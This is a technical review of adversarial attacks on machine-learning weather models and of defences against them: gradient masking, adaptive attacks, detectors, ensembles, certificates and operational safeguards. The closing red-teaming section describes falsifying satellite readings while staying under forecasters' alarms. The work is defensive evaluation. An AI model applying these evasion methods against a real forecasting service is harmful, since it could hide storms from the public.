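An attacker can get around PixelDefend's exploding gradients by treating the repeated computation as a step that changes nothing, because it hardly changes the picture. In a weather model the repeated computation is the forecast, so the same approximation would discard what the attacker wants to influence. A developer also could not remove the gradient growth without making the model less realistic. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that gradients must explode in any recurrent network that has settled into chaotic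 behaviour. The core of the proof applies to any model that computes its next state from its current one, including a weather model in a rollout. *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) demonstrates the growth in a network trained on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables.

### Getting past the growth

Careful optimisation can overcome part of the problem. Metz and colleagues tried to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk by computing gradients through 400 time steps, and no setting worked. When they split the calculation into shorter stretches, the robot learned to walk, but only for a narrow range of stretch lengths. Below that range it learned to lunge instead, and above it training failed.

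Vonich and Hakim had similar trouble with GraphCast in an earlier study, where their search for better starting states struggled with forecasts longer than five days. They solved this by optimising the first two days, then extending the forecast three days at a time and starting each search from the previous result. They also took smaller search steps for the longest forecasts. The method worked for every start date, and using ten times as many search steps did not improve the results appreciably. An attacker trying to produce a chosen false forecast faces much the same optimisation problem. A failed attack on a ten-day forecast is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the search tried to fit all ten days at once.

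Gradients can also vanish in a weather model. Vonich and Hakim found that GraphCast damps fine-grained noise in its first step, so a small gradient for that noise correctly reflects its small effect. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* reports a different case, in which very long FourCastNet forecasts grow out of control and then settle at a constant value. The gradient is then zero, so an attack would fail even though the model had already broken down.

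### Rounding

Reduced precision can erase a small perturbation. bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. Weather models usually work with standardised inputs, so if one standard deviation of surface temperature is 21 K, as in ERA5, that spacing corresponds to about 0.16 K. Rounding would then either remove a change of 0.07 K, roughly the larger reading of the GenCast budget for a background error of 1 K, or increase it to 0.16 K.

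This is a mild form of shattered gradient, since the gradient is computed for a smooth function but the model's output changes in jumps. Networks with binary (two-valued) numbers are an extreme case from image research. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), they show stronger gradient masking than full-precision networks, and their apparent advantage under attack is not real robustness.

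Higher numerical precision also lets a search work over longer forecasts. Vonich and Hakim limited their 32-bit optimisation to 14 days because longer forecasts need finer adjustments to the starting state. With 64-bit numbers they reached 32 days, and memory prevented them from going further. An evaluator should therefore attack a higher-precision copy of the model first, then test whether the perturbation still works at the precision the forecasting service uses.

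### Checks for a forecast model

The most direct check compares the response predicted by the gradient, Aδ, with the model's actual response, f(x + δ) − f(x). *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) made this comparison for a neural forecasting model, using its leading singular vector, scaled to several sizes, as the perturbation. The two responses agreed reasonably well when the perturbation was small.

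Varying the size of the perturbation also shows why a gradient fails. Where the gradient is informative, halving the perturbation halves the response. If halving a large perturbation hardly reduces the response, the forecast difference has levelled off. If the response stops shrinking at small sizes, the evaluator is measuring rounding errors. On the rough figures above, with rounding errors of up to 0.08 K, the useful range is only about 0.08 to 0.25 K at ten days, and there is none at 20 days.

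Agreement in this test means that the gradient describes the network correctly, which is all an attacker needs, but the network may still be wrong about the atmosphere. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes a comparison of GraphCast's gradients with those of MPAS-A, a physics-based model. GraphCast's sensitivity to moisture was about ten times too large and lacked the expected upstream pattern.

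The evaluator can test lead time in a similar way, starting with a single forecast step and lengthening the forecast gradually, as Vonich and Hakim did. If an attack works at five days but the search at ten days finds little, the evaluator should run the forecast from the five-day perturbation out to day ten. If that perturbation does more damage at day ten than the one designed for day ten, the ten-day search missed a stronger attack.

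If a model uses random numbers, Carlini and colleagues recommend first attacking it with those numbers fixed. An attack that still fails probably contains an error. Once it works, the evaluator can draw new random numbers during the search, average over them, and score the resulting perturbation on draws that the search never used. Otherwise the perturbation may work only on the few draws used to design it.

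A search that uses forward runs alone guards against misleading gradients of every kind. In one version, the evaluator changes all the inputs at once in a random pattern, runs the forecast with the pattern added and again with it subtracted, and uses the difference to estimate the slope in that direction. Both runs need the same random numbers, or sampling noise may hide the difference. With d independent inputs and N such pairs, the correlation between the estimated and true gradients is about √(N / (N + d)). For GenCast's 10 million inputs, 1,000 pairs give a correlation of only 0.01. If the evaluator restricts the search to 300 broad patterns drawn from the background error matrix B, the same 1,000 pairs give 0.88. The restricted search cannot find a weakness outside those patterns, but if it beats the gradient attack, the gradient attack needs fixing. (Winkler and Denhard's Arnoldi method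 also uses only forward runs.)

This kind of search is practical for someone with a copy of the model, but not for an outsider who can only watch an operational forecast. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries, a small number for a black-box attack, would take 500 days if the service ran the model once every 12 hours.

Carlini and colleagues' advice to test an attack on a deliberately broken model is also easy to apply to weather models. An evaluator could add a small extra term to a weather model so that one faint pattern in the starting state strengthens the wind in a chosen city by 10 m/s. If a search misses this planted weakness, its failure to find natural ones is only weak evidence that there are none.

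### Image checks that depend on classes

Some of the usual checks make little sense for a forecast. Carlini and colleagues expect a classifier's accuracy to fall to the level of random guessing under a large enough alteration, because an attacker who can change every pixel by half its range can turn any image plain grey. A temperature forecast has no guessing rate, and the nearest equivalent is the typical difference between two unrelated days, which is 8 K in the example. It also has no classes, so attacks that use only the predicted label to search along the boundary between classes do not apply. An evaluator can use them against a yes-or-no weather warning, but the result will depend on the warning's threshold.

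The requirement that an attack with no size limit succeed 100% of the time is also an unreliable test for weather models. An attacker can always turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, but there may be no starting state that produces a particular false forecast, as Deng and colleagues found with distant cyclone tracks.

Two other signs of gradient masking in classifiers are unreliable for weather models at long lead times. Once forecast differences have levelled off, a larger perturbation budget adds no further error, and random noise can cause as much error as a designed perturbation. Even a perfect model of the atmosphere would produce both results in a 20-day forecast. An evaluator can avoid the confusion by testing at shorter lead times, or by using an attack that targets a specific false forecast, which random noise would almost never produce.

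## Failed defences and what forecasting can do differently

Searches for adversarial examples can fail by accident, for instance when a long forecast makes gradients useless. In image research, many searches have failed because the people who built a defence tested it with an attack that wasn't designed to get around it. These defences looked effective until someone else designed a better attack.

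### The record in image classification

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and evaded them all. One method added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a network that reads handwritten digits, and trained it to give that label to altered pictures. The method caught 98.5% of the alterations made by an attacker who did not know about it. An attacker who knew about it and targeted the retrained network succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger.

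The 98.5% figure comes from alterations designed to fool a different network. A real attacker can usually read about a defence, or guess at it, before choosing the alteration. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which is designed to fool the network with its defence in place.

Athalye and colleagues ran such attacks in 2018 on nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the weaker one kept 15% against alterations half as large.

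Designers then began running adaptive tests of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences and broke them all, in most cases leaving the defended model no more accurate under attack than a baseline. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

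*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make testing depend less on the designer's skill. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the published figure for all but two models, and the drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them. They recommended it as a minimum test, which was wise, because a defence can pass any fixed test that does not suit it without being robust.

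*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from some recent defences that add a second, "dummy" output for each class. Training steers altered pictures of cats towards "dummy cat", which the model then reports as "cat". AutoAttack only pushes the picture away from "cat", so the picture often ends up in "dummy cat" and the model still gives the right answer. Pushing the picture away from both outputs at once cut a leading defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%.

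Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number above fifty. Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that robustness to small, bounded changes remains largely unsolved. The testing error has also spread to privacy research, where *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training data leak substantially more once the attack adapts to them.

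Adaptive attacks used to need an expert, but AI agents can now carry out some of them. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of AI agents broke 37% of real published defences without help. Those agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so the figure is probably much higher now. A weather service could use such agents to attack its own defences before relying on them.

### Detecting altered inputs

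A detector's output is a function of the input, so an attacker can add it to the quantity the search minimises. This also applies to weather data. Some of the ten detectors did badly even when the attacker did not do this. One measured how typical the network's internal activity on a picture was of the class the network had chosen, and on CIFAR-10 it rated 80% of adversarial examples as more typical than the originals. A statistical test that compared whole sets of pictures found no difference between natural and adversarial ones, even with sets of 10,000.

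Weather centres already screen observations with hand-written rules, which check each reading against its neighbours, earlier readings and a reasonable range around the best estimate. Mahendran and colleagues suggest adding tests for shifts in the distribution of the inputs. Such tests would limit a careless attacker, but Imgrund and colleagues usually evaded a chi-square test even though it had an advantage it would not have in practice.

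False alarms are another problem. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs. For a service that makes four analyses a day, or 1,460 a year, a 1% rate means about 15 false alarms a year. Somebody has to investigate each one before the forecast goes out. On CIFAR-10, the detectors trained on altered pictures had to flag 40% of normal pictures to catch 70% of attacks. At that rate, the service would have more than one false alarm a day. Imgrund and colleagues add that extreme weather is anomalous by definition, so the alarms would tend to come when the forecast matters most.

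Checks of physical balance are more promising. They would rule out alterations that work only because they create physically impossible states absent from the model's training data. An attacker could still use balanced alterations, but the real atmosphere responds to those too. The attack on GenCast was not restricted to balanced alterations, so it is unknown how well it would work under that constraint.

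### Cleaning inputs

Other defences are meant to remove the alteration before the image reaches the model. The simplest one that Carlini and Wagner tested replaces each pixel with the average of a three-by-three block. This blur undid 80% of the weaker adversarial examples made by an attacker who did not account for it. But the blur is equivalent to an extra layer at the front of the network, and an attacker who included that layer in the gradient calculation needed no larger alterations than without the blur.

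Data assimilation partly resembles blurring an image, because it pulls each reading towards the background forecast and neighbouring readings. An attacker with enough knowledge could account for assimilation when calculating the attack, just as they could for blurring. If assimilation only smoothed the readings, it would probably protect a forecast no better than blurring protects an image.

But assimilation also mixes in data that the attacker does not control, which a blur cannot do. Suppose several thermometers measure the same air, each as accurate as the background. The analysis is then the plain average of the background and all the readings. If one reading is 1 K too warm, the analysis is 0.5 K too warm with one thermometer but only 0.09 K too warm with ten.

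This protection depends on who controls the other readings. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 weather satellites run by US agencies and the US Navy, 14 by European organisations and 3 by Chinese ones, out of nearly a hundred in use. Overlap between satellites therefore helps much more against someone who has broken into one satellite than against a government that operates dozens. It helps least where observations are sparse, and an attacker can choose to target those places.

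Timing is a further obstacle, because an attacker must choose the false readings before the analysis exists, whereas someone altering a picture already has it. Imgrund and colleagues propose designing the alteration using a forecast of the analysis made from earlier states. The errors in that forecast are much larger than the alteration, so the attack may lose some of its effect.

### Randomness and ensembles

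Carlini and Wagner considered all but one of the ten detectors completely broken. The exception ran the network 30 times, with different parts randomly switched off each time, and flagged a picture if the answers varied. Their first adaptive attack failed, since the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. They then searched for alterations that fooled many of these partial networks at once, which worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the alterations had to be about five times as large as for an unprotected network, but they were still invisible.

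GenCast's randomness gives less protection. Its members share one set of parameters and one starting state, and Imgrund and colleagues moved the median of five members in their attack. An ensemble that starts each member from a slightly different analysis has a similar weakness, because every member inherits the same false readings. All the members can move together, so a narrow spread is no sign that the input is clean.

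Mahendran and colleagues suggest that ensembles could still restrict an attacker, who would have to find an alteration that works on most members, and that an unusually wide spread could be a warning. Their argument is more convincing for an ensemble of different models. The starting states that Vonich and Hakim fitted to GraphCast helped Pangu-Weather much less, so an alteration designed for one model may not work fully on another. But an attacker can search against both models together, as Carlini and Wagner did with their thinned networks, and the thirteen defences broken in 2020 included ensembles of several networks.

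It would be useful to measure how much larger an alteration has to be to fool two weather models instead of one. A fivefold increase would matter more in forecasting than it did on CIFAR-10. If the alterations to GenCast were about 7% of the background error, a fivefold increase would bring them to about 35%, which routine statistics should detect easily.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has lasted better than other defences without a proof. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it still holds up against adaptive attacks, but it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy and does not protect against types of alteration absent from training. A weather model trained against independent changes at each grid point might therefore remain vulnerable to broad, balanced changes, which are the most likely to get through assimilation.

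The result also depends on the attack used in training. Several of the thirteen defences combined adversarial training with a new idea, and Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. The designers had trained against an attack too weak to find the worst alterations. The best available attack on GenCast is only an approximation, so it could easily be too weak as well.

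Mahendran and colleagues advise forecasters against the usual method of adversarial training, because small changes in the real atmosphere often should produce very different weather. They would train only on alterations that target a specific weakness in the model, where a small change greatly alters the output but should not. Even then, they expect the training to require substantial computation and possibly worsen forecasts in other situations. Their white paper, dated February 2026, comes from the technology company Eviden and was written for Destination Earth, a European Union initiative in which ECMWF takes part, but it represents their views, not ECMWF's.

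This is sensible advice, although the white paper includes no experiment to support it. The difficulty is knowing when the output should not change. For some alterations, this can be worked out from theory, so a developer could, for example, train the model to let an unbalanced bump in the height field disperse. For balanced alterations, the developer would need to run a physics-based model from the altered state and use its response as the target instead of the original forecast.

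Imgrund and colleagues are doubtful for a different reason. They expect adversarial training to require too much compute to be practical for leading forecasting models, or to make them less accurate than physics-based ones. They recommend that developers at least test each new model against attacks like theirs.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a given size limit can move the output outside a stated range, even under attacks not yet invented. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) devised one for models that output numbers and used it on networks that draw boxes around objects in pictures. Their method, median smoothing, runs the model many times, adding fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every input value on each run, and takes the median of the outputs.

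The proof depends on the overlap between two clouds of noisy inputs, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. Suppose that the centres are half a noise level apart, so that ‖δ‖₂ = 0.5σ. For normally distributed noise, anything that happens in 31% of the runs from x can happen in at most 50% of the runs from x + δ. Take the value that 31% of the outputs from x fall below. At most half of the outputs from x + δ can fall below it, so their median cannot be lower than that value. By the same argument, the median cannot be higher than the 69th percentile of the outputs from x. In general, the two limits are the percentiles

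N(−‖δ‖₂ / σ) and N(+‖δ‖₂ / σ)

where N is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose that two-day temperature forecasts made with this noise are normally distributed around 15 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. An alteration with a length of half the noise level can move the median only to between 14 and 16 °C. An older method uses the mean instead and requires the lowest and highest values the model could produce. With limits of −90 and 60 °C, it guarantees only a mean between about −14 and 37 °C, because the alteration might push some forecasts to those limits.

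Median smoothing needs no retraining and works on any model, but the number of inputs is an obstacle because ‖δ‖₂ measures the total length of the alteration. Changing each of the 5 million values in one of GenCast's input states by 7% of the noise level gives a total length of 0.07 × √5,000,000, or about 157 noise levels. The certificate is then uninformative, because it only bounds the forecast between the lowest and highest possible outputs.

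| Change per value, as a share of the noise level | Number of independent values | Total length, in noise levels | Percentiles that bound the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022% | 5 million | 0.5 | 31st and 69th |
| 0.25% | 5 million | 5.6 | All but about one run in 90 million at each end |
| 7% | 5 million | 157 | No useful bound |
| 7% | 300 | 1.2 | 11th and 89th |

Adding more noise does not help in practice. If the background error is 1 K and the attacker changes each value by 0.07 K, the noise would have to be about 310 K to get back to the 31st and 69th percentiles. A different kind of noise would not help much either. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the budget limits each value separately, the change that smoothing can certify shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number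 of values. The proof covers a very wide class of noise that is independent from one value to the next.

The last row of the table shows a possible way round this. A developer could add noise to only 300 broad patterns drawn from the background error matrix B, and measure the alteration only in those patterns. A 51-member ensemble like ECMWF's would then be large enough. With 51 runs, the lowest output has a 95% chance of lying below the true 6th percentile, which is enough to certify alterations up to about 1.6 times the noise level. The certificate would not cover alterations outside the 300 patterns, and assimilation removes many but not all of these.

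A certificate also limits only how far the forecast can move from the model's forecast for the original input. That is suitable for attacks that use false readings, but if the air itself has changed, the correct forecast may lie outside the certified range. The certified digit classifier failed on hand-edited digits for the same reason.

Researchers are still working on certificates for regression. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) covers models that output a single number, and *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) tests smoothing on another kind of forecast. Imgrund and colleagues note that no certifiably robust weather model exists yet.

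### Safeguards in the forecasting process

Because detection, adversarial training and certificates all look weak, Imgrund and colleagues argue that weather services should delay large-scale use of learned models unless they can fully trust their data sources. ECMWF already had two such models in operation when the paper appeared in October 2025, and other services have followed. Mahendran and colleagues consider attacks unlikely and do not ask for a delay. They rely mostly on data-security procedures, such as access controls and encrypted processing of satellite data.

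Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that using only trusted data would make forecasts less accurate because there would be fewer observations. It would also leave fewer correct readings to offset a false one if an attacker got into a trusted source. How urgent a delay is depends largely on how well forecasting's existing safeguards work, and image classifiers had no comparable safeguards.

**Independent physics-based forecasts.** Imgrund and colleagues consider checking a learned model against a physics-based one whenever it predicts extreme weather. They object that an attacker who hides a storm would never trigger the check, since the learned forecast would show nothing extreme. This is true of a check that waits for a trigger, but the services described earlier still run physics-based models, so they can compare the two forecasts every time. For example, if a physics-based forecast from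 the same analysis still showed Cyclone Amphan's rain, a forecaster would see that it conflicted with the altered GenCast forecast.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a disagreement does not prove an attack, because learned models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones. The forecaster still has to decide which model to believe. Treating every serious disagreement as a possible storm would be safer, but it would produce more false warnings.

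The comparison can also miss errors, because both models normally start from the same analysis. False readings distort both forecasts, so the comparison reveals only the part of the error caused by the learned model's excess response. A false change of 25 °C in a two-day temperature forecast would stand out, but one of 3 °C might pass for ordinary disagreement between models.

An attacker could also try to fool both the learned and the physics-based model. Mahendran and colleagues call attacks on physics-based models infeasible because they would need too much computing. That claim seems too strong if the attacker is a government with its own weather service, since weather centres have calculated the sensitivities of physics-based models for decades. But such an attacker could use only alterations that the physics-based model also responds to, and those probably have much smaller effects.

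This safeguard will last only as long as services keep an independent physics-based forecast. In Canada's hybrid system, the learned model steers the large-scale patterns of the physics-based one, so both forecasts could contain the same error.

**Repeated forecasts.** A photograph gets classified once, but a weather service that runs its model four times a day would issue about ten more forecasts in the two and a half days between Imgrund and colleagues' alterations and the storm's peak. The storm could reappear in any of those forecasts unless the attacker kept falsifying data, and each later alteration would have less time to grow.

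In the example with one thermometer, a reading that is 1 K too warm shifts the analysis by 0.5 K. If the attacker repeats it every six hours, and errors double every two days, the error builds up in the background and the shift grows to about 1.1 K. If the attacker then stops, accurate readings remove more than nine tenths of the shift within a day. Persisting produces a larger shift, but the attacker has to keep control of the data and risk discovery for the whole period.

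A storm that vanishes between one forecast and the next would also attract attention. An attacker could instead introduce the false data gradually, which Imgrund and colleagues think could make the attack harder to detect. Even if the storm reappears in the forecast a day before landfall, it may be too late to evacuate.

**Later verification.** The operators of an image classifier in everyday use seldom learn the correct labels, whereas forecasters see the actual weather within days. Verification comes too late to prevent the first attack, and a single storm missed because of an attack would look like any other bad forecast. Repeated attacks would be easier to notice, for example if the learned model kept failing in one region while the physics-based model did not.

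A service that has kept its observations can also rerun a failed forecast, leaving out one data source at a time. If the rerun predicts the missed storm when a particular satellite is left out, that satellite's data is worth checking. One such result is weak evidence, because with nearly a hundred satellites, there will probably be at least one uncorrupted satellite whose removal improves almost any bad forecast by chance. Stronger evidence would require that leaving out the same satellite improve several failed forecasts.

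### Testing the safeguards

No published attack on a weather model had to get past all these safeguards, so the safeguards' strength is as uncertain as that of an image defence before its first adaptive test. Mahendran and colleagues recommend red-teaming, in which a service has its own team play the attacker. For a realistic test, that team could falsify simulated readings from one satellite over several days and run them through a separate copy of the real assimilation system. The team would try to cause the largest possible error in a warning while keeping the disagreement between the learned and physics-based forecasts within its usual range and avoiding sudden jumps between successive forecasts.

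The team should score the adaptive attack by the harm it does before anyone raises an alarm, with the alarms set to a false-alarm rate that forecasters would accept. It should also run an attack that ignores the safeguards and score it the same way. If that attack does more harm than the adaptive one, the adaptive search was too weak and the test provides little evidence about how well the safeguards work.
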